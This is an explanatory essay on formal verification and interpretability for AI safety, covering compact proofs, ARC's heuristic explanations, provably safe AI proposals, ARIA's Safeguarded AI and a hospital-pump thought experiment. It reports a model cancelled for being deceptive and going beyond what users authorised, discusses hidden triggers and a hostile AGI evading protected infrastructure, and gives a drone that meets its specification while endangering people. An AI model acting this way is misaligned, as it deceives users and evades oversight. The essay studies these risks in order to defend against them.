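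### Errors that cancel for no known reason

The method's main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. After the team had described the main pattern in each weight matrix, the remainder looked like noise. It was small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way its parts could combine.

Suppose an output includes 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. The total is typically about 1 if their signs are unrelated, because they mostly cancel, but it reaches 100 if they all have the same sign. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors mostly cancel, which may require adding them all up. In a network with several layers, the worst-case error from each layer feeds into the calculation for the next.

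Gross and colleagues encountered this problem with the attention scores, which are computed by multiplying several matrices together. Simplifying the final product caused little error. Simplifying each matrix first would have made the proof shorter, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the actual errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability research would not solve the problem, because there would be no such explanation to find.

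### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, funded the experiment. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, nevertheless describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. That means proving an absence of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, almost everyone believes that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because nothing suggests otherwise, but nobody has proved it.

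ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and then gives a best estimate. It gives one tenth for the digits of π and a total of about 1 for the 10,000 errors. Someone who later discovers that the errors share a sign has to revise the estimate. A proof never needs such a revision because it has already allowed for that possibility. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. It roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

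An estimate without a proof could rest on a bad explanation, so ARC needed a way to compare explanations. Its method, surprise accounting, adds two amounts, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, or how many coincidences it relies on. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains once one accepts the explanation. If ten fair coins all land heads, for example, the surprise is ten bits, one for each coin.

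ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

An observer might notice that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three times out of four if its inputs are random. This costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each of the 256 outputs now carries only log₂(4/3) bits of surprise, and the total is

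1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits.

The lower half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the upper half, with ANDs and ORs swapped and the NOT gates matched up in a similar way. The final gate therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits, one for each feature that had to match, and leaves no remaining surprise, so the total falls from 256 bits to 23.

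The 23-bit explanation is also a proof. The explanation that mentions only the final gate is not a proof, but it still accounts for more than half of the surprise. ARC sees this as the method's advantage over proof, where partial understanding gives only a worthless guarantee. The method also handles memorised facts reasonably, since a table listing the facts counts as the explanation if no other explanation has less total surprise.

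This disadvantage is serious for safety because a network with a hidden trigger might behave well on all but one input in a trillion, and an estimate that assumes no hidden structure would miss the trigger. ARC hopes to reduce this risk by fitting the explanation while the network trains, so that whatever training puts into the network also has to appear in the explanation. ARC had no working algorithm for this when it published the proposal.

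ARC's later results are still far from that goal. In October 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce a very rare output. Extrapolating from the models' internal scores worked better than running the models on random inputs. Searching for inputs that trigger the output worked better still, although it relies less on the kind of reasoning ARC wants to develop. In 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC published a conjecture that captures part of the hope behind ARC's work. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely in a random circuit, the property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly.

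### The distance to frontier models

None of this work has proved that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, will behave safely. It also hasn't proved how accurate they are, even on a narrow task.

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters and only classified images. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a small language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It tests whether the model's choice of next token stays the same when the numbers representing a text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 test inputs. But the method approximates the network and multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and random tests exposed some false certificates when that factor was 1.5. Raising it to 2 removed the known failures and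 lowered the certified share to 40%. Because the guarantee depends on a factor adjusted after testing, it is not a proof in the sense used for seL4.

The team behind NeuralSAT has also begun to extend its methods to larger GPT models. Faster verifiers would help with size, but they wouldn't settle which property to verify. A harmful request and a harmless one may differ by a single word, while two wordings of the same request can be far apart when represented as lists of numbers. Local robustness therefore has little to do with whether a model refuses to help with a weapon or tells the truth about its own work. Nobody has written a specification for either behavior that a verifier could use.

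Some researchers would rather extract an explicit program from a network and verify the program. This avoids reasoning about the weights, but the program must capture what the network has learned, which is hard even for a small network. In work on compact proofs, researchers could explain almost everything about a one-layer network that picks the largest of four numbers, but their shortest useful proofs still left about 30% of the inputs without a guarantee.

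## Proposals to make AI safe by proof

People could verify an explicit program extracted from a network with the methods used on seL4 and CompCert. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a plan for AI safety on that possibility. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. They assume that some AGI will be hostile or will work for hostile people, but even a hostile AGI cannot prove a false theorem to a sound checker. People could therefore leave almost all the work to untrusted AI systems, as long as those systems have to prove that the results are safe.

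### From a trained network to a proved program

The plan has five steps:

1. A network learns a task, such as translation, from data.
2. People write a specification, with AI systems helping them notice what they have left out.
3. An AI system turns what the network has learned into an ordinary program.
4. An AI system proves that the program meets the specification and attaches the proof.
5. Hardware checks the proof, and refuses to run any program that lacks one.

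The network itself would not normally be deployed, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" to verify easily. They think little would be lost, because they argue that ordinary code could do the same job just as fast once the learning is over. Networks beat other methods at the learning itself because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the error, so training can improve them gradually. A search through all possible Python programs can't improve gradually in this way.

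They suggest two ways to carry out step 3. A language model could write the program directly, or researchers could use interpretability tools to recover the algorithm from the network's weights. They admit that a system may need to be an AGI to write out its own knowledge, since humans are the only species that does this fairly well. Some researchers think that would be too late.

Step 5 extends proof-carrying code from one operating system to much of the world's equipment. Graphics processors would run only proved programs, and drones and DNA synthesisers would check a formal rule before each action. If someone tampered with a device, it would erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it by drone. In their plan, the design program, the processor running it, the synthesiser and the drone would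 each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past all four. The plan works only if every maker of powerful hardware takes part, which Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require.

"We only need to understand the specs and the proof verifier," they write, and the verifier can be a few hundred lines long. Nobody would have to understand the program or the proof. The same was true of Necula and Lee's packet filters, but the specification for those filters only covered which memory they could access.

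### Programs extracted from small networks

There is little published evidence about steps 3 and 4 together. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one success with a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool analysed the network and produced Python code for its algorithm, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers, including those outside the training data.

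Binary addition shows what such an extraction could look like. A network that reads two numbers one digit at a time, from the right, only has to remember whether there is a carry. Suppose a tool finds the internal quantity that stores the carry c and works out two rules. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and c are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The program repeats these rules for each pair of digits. Its invariant is that, after k digits,

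output so far + c · 2ᵏ = sum of the last k digits of each number, read as numbers.

Both sides of the equation are 0 at the start. Each pass keeps them equal because the two input digits and the old carry add up to the output digit plus twice the new carry. The program is therefore correct for numbers of any length, which no amount of testing could establish for the network.

The proof covers only the program, so the network might still add long numbers incorrectly. This does no harm if the program replaces the network. But addition is an unusually favourable case, since everyone already knew the specification and any programmer could have written the code. The speaker calls it a toy example and mentions a forthcoming benchmark with a broader set of algorithmic tasks. For recognising a stop sign or answering a question, there is no equation to prove, and nobody has extracted a program that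 does either as well as a network.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a more general proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or put a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

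This version needs no extracted program. The AI system can remain a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approves it or approves each of its outputs before anyone acts on them. People do have to trust the world model, however, and should ideally be able to understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many cases the world model will be easier to understand than the AI system. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

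They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Level 0 | Intermediate levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
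| Specification | None | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that relies on networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | None | 2: a standard set of tests; 5: automated attacks guided by the system's internal states; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

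A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 allows testing, as long as it is possible to calculate how much of the system's behaviour remains untested. The scale puts a human-readable proof at the top, but according to a footnote, level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the checker.

A guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the world model. Suppose engineers prove that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the plan will be safe in reality with probability at least

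(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 90% for a hundred steps but only 37% for a thousand. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. A monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two stopped matching. Finding ε is the hard part because it measures how often the model is wrong about the world, which nobody can prove from the model itself.

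### A drone that must not leave its site

A small example shows how far a proof about a device can be from the safety people want. Suppose a company has to prove that its drone never crosses the boundary of its site. Let d be the distance left to the boundary, v the drone's speed towards it, and b the weakest deceleration that the drone can always achieve. The drone needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the controller has to maintain the invariant

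d ≥ v²/(2b).

Slowing down preserves the invariant that the distance left, d, is at least the stopping distance. After t seconds of slowing at rate b, both distances have shrunk by vt − bt²/2. Slowing faster only adds to the margin. Before the controller accepts any other command, it checks whether the command could break the invariant in the worst case before the next check, and if so, it slows the drone instead. Since d is always at least the stopping distance, which is never negative, the drone never crosses the boundary.

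If the braking rate b is 5 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. If the controller checks ten times a second and the drone can also speed up at 5 metres per second squared, it must start slowing when about 44 metres remain.

People want to know that the drone will harm nobody outside the site, and inferring this from the theorem takes eight further assumptions. The first five make the theorem true of the real drone, and the other three connect the boundary with harm to people outside it.

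| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The readings of position and speed are accurate | Someone forges the satellite signal |
| The drone can always slow at 5 metres per second squared | A tailwind cuts this to 4, and the drone stops 6 metres outside |
| The processor runs the proved program, and on time | A chip overheats, or someone swaps the circuit board |
| The proof checker and the compiler are correct | The checker has a soundness bug |
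| The boundary on the map is the real one | The company has sold part of the site |
| Nothing dangerous leaves the site without the drone | The drone drops a load that lands outside |
| Nobody outside comes to harm through information from the drone | A burglar uses its camera |
| Whoever sets the boundary wants to protect the people outside | An attacker gets permission to redraw it |

Engineers can weaken some of these assumptions. They can allow for a known error in the position, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors so that an attacker would have to forge more than one signal. But each of these changes relies on new assumptions, for example that an attacker cannot forge all the signals at once.

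If each of the eight has at most a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is at most 8%, whether or not the failures are connected. The company could then claim at least a 92% chance of a year without harm. The proof is certain, but the 1% figures have to come from measurements and experience.

The example also shows a weakness in Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that theirs is the only path to controllable AGI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the theorem guarantees only that the property fails in some situation the axioms allow. Without the assumption about deceleration, nobody can prove that the drone stays on its site, because the axioms then allow a drone that can't slow down, even if the real one can. A proof may therefore be missing only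 because the axioms leave out a fact about the device. The argument works better for a computer cut off from the outside world, where the axioms can describe every state the machine can reach.

### Incomplete models of the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to rely on. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much about an AI system acting in the real world. At best he expects guarantees about rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

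Omohundro replied to Dickson that people do have a complete theory of the fundamental physics behind everyday life, and that this theory breaks down only in extreme conditions, such as near black holes. He also pointed to the world's five million bridges, many of which have lasted for centuries. Engineers design bridges with tested equations and tables of material properties. An AI system could state those design rules in Lean and prove that a new bridge follows them.

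He also denied that a long-term guarantee requires a long simulation. A weight bouncing on a spring without friction keeps the same total energy E, so its distance x from the resting point always satisfies

½kx² ≤ E,

where k is the stiffness of the spring. If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from that point, however long it bounces. The drone's invariant works in the same way, since it covers flights of any length without predicting any of them.

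These replies work for some machines, but much of Dickson's objection still holds. A critic in the same exchange noted that nobody derives how water freezes from fundamental physics alone, and that engineers rely on measurements instead. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. Good design rules also take time to develop. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood bridges better. No comparable body of tested rules exists for what happens when a highly capable AI system deals with people, companies and governments.

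In DNA synthesis, the difficulty of a safety proof depends heavily on the property to be proved. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, says that proving DNA safe would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's demand that a design program produce only molecules that are provably safe for humans, but a much weaker one to another goal in the same literature, a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That proof needs a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for comparing orders with the list. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a new, unlisted danger will pass the check.

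People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should allow for a range of human behaviour rather than predict what a person will do, and that safety should be required across the whole range. For example, a self-driving car might have to be safe however a pedestrian moves, at speeds of up to three metres per second. But if the range includes jumping in front of the car without warning, the car can hardly ever pass a pavement at normal speed. The range could exclude this behaviour, but then the proof would not cover a pedestrian who jumps out.

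Dalrymple and colleagues have two general replies. The first is that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover everything the system might do. People also may not be able to audit the AI system's own model. The second, better reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and in a world model those beliefs are at least written down where others can challenge them.

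*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel as worrying that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. For ordinary machines, this matters much less than a tailwind or a forged signal, because a new theory must still agree with the measurements engineers already rely on.

### Omohundro's narrower claim

Some critics doubted that anyone could verify a system as complicated as an AGI. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, and mentions a proof in progress that even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Omohundro replied to similar objections that nobody has to verify arbitrary software. Engineers can design a system so that it can be proved correct, as the seL4 team did by keeping shared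 data to a minimum. This is a fair reply to any worst-case result, but it does not help with a network that has already been trained.

One critic asked whether Omohundro was claiming that people could prove a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. He wanted software to have no security holes, hardware to leak no secrets, and equipment to refuse any request that lacks a proof that the request obeys the rules. This is more modest than the 2023 paper's aim that no AGI would ever be deployed unless it consisted of proof-carrying code.

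The narrower aim avoids a good objection about software. A proof that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, through a series of harmless-looking requests, would need a model of every server the program might contact. If the servers are verified instead, each proof concerns only the server's own code and holds whatever the program sends.

The weakness of Omohundro's proposal is the equipment that has not been replaced. Another critic suggested that a hostile AGI could build its own hidden factories and ignore the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His plans for lasting safety require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before then to be the most dangerous. He also expects the necessary changes to come only after large AI-powered attacks.

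Dickson also predicted that advances in AI would not greatly help formal verification until it was too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI systems did write long and difficult proofs in Lean and Rocq during 2026, which supports Omohundro on this question. But making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problems of modelling the world and choosing the specification.

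### What counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, because people disagree about whether someone was harmed in borderline cases. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so the result depends on which alternative is used. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug that saves a patient's life but damages her hearing, when another drug would have saved her without the damage. The recommendation harmed her compared with the better drug, but not compared with no treatment. Whoever writes the specification has to choose between these comparisons, because logic doesn't determine which one to use.

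Proving that a chatbot's advice won't harm someone would require an extremely detailed world model, because the outcome depends on many facts about that person's life. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to find out what a network believes, which is an unsolved problem in interpretability.

Several proposals avoid defining harm in full. Engineers can sometimes specify what a whole machine must do even if they cannot specify its parts. For instance, nobody can formally define which pixels show a pedestrian, but a rule that the car must not hit anyone is much easier to state. A verifier could also require a plan to be acceptable under several different definitions of harm. Or the specification could be stricter than necessary, for example by requiring that the system have no incentive to influence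 the outside world. But the collision rule needs a world model that includes pedestrians, a plan may have to be very cautious to satisfy every definition of harm, and a system that doesn't influence the outside world isn't much use.

Another option is to use a trained network to classify what counts as harm and write only the rest of the specification in logic. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at level 4 of 7. The proof would then guarantee that the AI system never does anything the network classifies as harmful, but all the network's mistakes would carry over to the guarantee.

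The choice is also political, because people disagree about which risks are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think societies should settle this by collective deliberation, and they count outsiders' ability to read and criticise a written specification as an advantage of their approach. The advantage is real for a rule about drones but shrinks as specifications get longer, because few members of the public could criticise one as long as seL4's.

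### Behaviour that satisfies the words

A gap in a specification matters more when a capable system is searching for the best way to do its job. Suppose an AI system controls the drone from the earlier example and has to deliver parcels to a house just outside the site. It flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second, at a height of 30 metres, and releases a parcel 44 metres before it. The parcel falls for about two and a half seconds and, ignoring air resistance, lands more than five metres outside. The drone stops before the boundary, so it has met its specification, but the parcel has landed where someone may have been standing. A less capable system would probably never have found this way of delivering the parcel.

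Dalrymple and colleagues write that a simple proxy for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises against it. They discuss this as Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

Part of their answer is that a system should be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike many measures of reward. A system that earns more reward for ever fewer accidents always has an incentive to look for tricks, while one that only has to keep the risk below a fixed limit can stop once it gets there. This removes the pressure that comes from the safety rule, but not the pressure that comes from the system's task. In the drone example above, the pressure came from the task of delivering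 parcels, not from the boundary itself.

They also expect AI systems to help write better specifications, by criticising drafts and finding cases in which two drafts disagree. Lahiri's TiCoder showed that such examples help people judge code. An AI system that looked for surprising ways to meet the drone's specification might well find the falling parcel, and a person could then add a rule about loads. It is hard to know how many such gaps would remain after the search, especially if the system that later controls the drone searches better than the one that checked the rules.

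### Cost and competition

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified tools and software, but he objects to treating this as a substitute for work on the safety of general-purpose AI. He thinks a developer who offered only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect proved programs to be at least as fast as networks. A computer also has to check each proof only once and can remember the result. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the work comes at the beginning. Once people have good specifications and methods of proof, they can reuse them for each new AI system, whereas thorough testing has to start again every time.

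These replies deal with the resources needed to run and check a program, but Hatfield-Dodds's doubt is about what the program can do. A program's speed does not matter if no one can extract one that answers questions as well as a language model. The 2024 design avoids this problem by keeping the network, but then the network is limited to outputs that the verifier can approve. For code or a control signal, this limit may matter little, and customers may pay extra for the guarantee. For open-ended advice, the verifier would have to reject nearly everything or approve answers it cannot check.

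Tegmark and Omohundro propose a law requiring proofs from everyone, which could remove the competitive pressure. They compare it to the rule that drug companies must prove to government experts that their products are safe. But companies know how to test drugs on people, while nobody yet knows how to write the specification an AGI would have to meet. The law would also have to apply in every country that makes or uses powerful chips.

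### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a practical test of these ideas. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, was its first director, and work began in mid-2024. The programme's original aim was to use frontier AI in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". One part of the programme would build tools for writing models and proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams joined the third part.

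ARIA dropped the training part of the programme first and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple explained the decision in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). He had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, and he thought he probably would not have chosen any of the teams competing for the money.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems but let existing projects finish. One of these, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains and is now testing its methods with companies. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but that rapid progress had since disproved the assumption that high-risk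 AI might not become openly available. This seriously weakened the original idea, because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same abilities without one.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to prove critical software and hardware correct. She notes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions. Part of the funding therefore goes to tools that help people examine these, for example by revealing hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

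The first target is cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million funding call for teams that would work in eight-week sprints so they could raise their ambitions as AI improved. By early December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

AI systems became good at proofs faster than the programme had expected, so ARIA no longer saw a need to pay for that half of the original proposal. Agreement on the other half, putting powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, did not come nearly as fast. ARIA did not conclude that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices.

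### Where a specification exists

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated the objection that nobody can formally specify "Don't harm humans", and replied that proofs about simpler properties could already do a great deal for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise think secure software, location limits and remote off-switches may be feasible even if their most ambitious ideas are not. The table lists some of the properties in these proposals from narrow to broad.

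| Property | What the specification has to describe | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A program touches only permitted memory | Addresses and instructions | Proved for real software |
| A program reads and writes only what a policy allows | Programs, objects and permissions | Proved for particular builds of seL4 |
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | The login software and everything that could bypass it | Feasible for well-defined systems, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials |
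| A chip stops working after a certain date or outside a certain area | Its clock, its location sensor and all forms of tampering | Feasible for the software; proofs against every physical attack are a research goal |
| A synthesiser rejects listed DNA sequences | The list and the rule for comparison | Feasible for the software, with the same doubt about tampering |
| A molecule is safe for humans | Human biology | No adequate model |
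| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Harm, and the life of every user | No accepted specification |
| An AGI does not drive humanity extinct | Everything such a system could do in the world | No specification |

The narrow properties concern things that a computer stores or controls, such as an address, a permission or a list. An engineer can state them without predicting what anyone will do with the result. For these properties, the proposals would extend methods that already work. Ammann recalls that in an American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. AI systems that write proofs should make verifying such components much cheaper.

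Because the broad properties concern consequences, proving them requires two things that better theorem provers do not supply: a model of whatever lies between the output and the person it affects, and a decision about which consequences are acceptable.

Some narrow guarantees would still limit a dangerous AI system. Engineers could run an AI agent inside a verified container and prove that the agent can reach only the files and connections that a policy lists, whatever its abilities or goals. The proof would be about the container, so it would hold even if nobody understood the agent. But most useful agents have permission to send messages or write code, and the proof does not cover what people do with those messages or that code.

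## Whether checking can replace interpretability

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people need to understand only the specification and the checker suggests a broader argument for doing without interpretability:

1. People can specify every property that matters for safety.
2. Someone, probably an AI system, can find a proof that a given system has those properties.
3. People can trust the checker that accepts the proof.
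4. A system with such proofs is safe enough to use.
5. Therefore nobody needs to understand the system.

The first premise holds for memory addresses but not for harm to people. The second holds for many explicit programs but not for large trained networks. The third nearly holds if several independent checkers accept the proof.

Even if the first three premises were true, the fourth would need a defence. If "every property that matters" includes properties nobody has thought of, the fourth premise follows almost immediately, but then nobody could ever know that the first is true. The argument is useful only if the phrase means every property people have listed, in which case the fourth premise assumes that the list is good enough.

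The conclusion is also too broad, because a proof may guarantee the wrong thing if nobody understands the specification. At most, the argument could show that nobody has to understand the artefact or why it meets its specification.

### A pump with a proof and no explanation

Imagine a hospital pump that gives a patient a painkiller when she presses a button. An AI system wrote the control program and proved that the motor never makes more than 100 turns in any 60 minutes. Each turn delivers 0.1 milligrams, so the patient never gets more than 10 milligrams an hour. The proof assumes that the pump's clock never goes backwards. Several checkers have accepted the proof, but nobody can follow it or the program.

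People who value understanding think it would help the hospital notice dangers missing from the specification, diagnose failures, predict the effects of changes in the surroundings, and revise the specification. We should ask whether tests, monitoring or another proof could provide the same help in each case.

Suppose a program is proven to give a patient no more than 10 milligrams of a drug an hour, but nobody listed the danger of receiving 100 milligrams in a day. The hourly limit still allows 240. Neither the proof nor a perfect understanding of the program would reveal this danger, because it depends on how the drug affects the patient's body. A doctor could spot it from the specification alone, and the hospital could also discover it by watching the first patients closely.

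AI companies already find some dangers by observation. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model after incidents that its earlier tests had missed. It turned the incidents into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. This method does not require an explanation of how the model works, but a failure has to happen before anyone can learn from it.

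Testing can't easily rule out very rare failures either. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the probability is no higher than p, testers need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p.

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million by testing takes about three million trials without a failure, all of them similar to real use. A pump maker might manage this in a simulator, but nobody can do it for an AI system's behaviour in situations that have never occurred.

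The proof can help engineers diagnose a fault. If a patient gets 20 milligrams in an hour, they know that something outside the proved program must have gone wrong, such as the clock, the motor or the chip. But if patients get too little, the theorem doesn't help, because a pump that never turns also satisfies it. Engineers could disable parts of the program and see what changes. With 1,000 parts and a thousand simulated cases a second, they could try every pair in about eight minutes and every set of three in about two days, but every set of four would take more than a year. With an explanation of the program, they would know where to look first.

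Tests can also show that something is wrong without showing why. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. TheZvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company hopes to train future models from the same base. OpenAI didn't need to explain the deception to cancel the release, but an explanation would help it avoid training the same behaviour into the next model.

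A change in the program's surroundings is a harder test of the argument. Suppose the hospital starts using a drug five times as strong. The theorem about motor turns gives the new maximum of 50 milligrams an hour without any insight into the program. But suppose that, with the original drug, the patient receives 10 milligrams between 1:40 and 1:50 on a night when the clocks go back from 2:00 to 1:00. The proof's assumption about the clock fails, so the theorem no longer applies. An engineer who knew that the program stores the local time of each turn could predict the result. Twenty minutes after the last dose, the clock reads 1:10, so the program finds no turns in the previous hour and allows another 10 milligrams.

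A check could also have found this problem. Engineers can set the clock back in a simulator, or try to prove the theorem for a clock that jumps. If the proof fails, the verifier might produce the exact sequence of button presses that causes the overdose. Somebody still has to think of checking the clock, but the proof makes that easier because its list of assumptions includes the clock, while a program that people understand but have not verified has no such list.

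A trained network doesn't come with a list of the conditions it depends on. For example, the predictions of one pneumonia model depended on hospitals continuing to treat asthma patients aggressively, but its documentation didn't have to mention this. Checking is much less able to replace understanding in such cases, because nobody can test or prove the effect of a change without first suspecting that it matters.

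Finally, suppose the hospital wants to add a daily limit. Naur thought that a program whose programmers had left could not be changed safely until someone rebuilt their theory of it. An AI system that can write a new program and proof in an afternoon weakens his point, since the hospital can replace the old program without rebuilding that theory. But the new program may behave differently wherever the specification leaves a choice open. If the old pump spread doses evenly and nurses relied on that, the replacement could surprise them. Running the two programs side by side would reveal some of these differences. A doctor would still have to choose the daily limit, which requires understanding the drug and the patients but not the program.

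The argument is therefore fairly good for an explicit program with a narrow job. Other methods can mostly replace understanding the program, provided that somebody asks the right question and the hospital can recover from the first failure. Neither condition is safe to assume for a general-purpose AI system with wide access to the world.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they had prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although they were still uncertain why it worked.

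Plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol. Researchers stopped the trial early because more of these participants developed cancer than in the comparison group.

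London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths. He also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model. Every outcome in the data reflects the treatment the patient received, so asthma is probably only the most noticeable distortion, and correcting the model's asthma rating by hand leaves the less obvious ones in place. In London's view, the model correctly predicted who would die under existing care and could have helped hospitals find patients who needed more than the usual treatment, but it would have been a mistake to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

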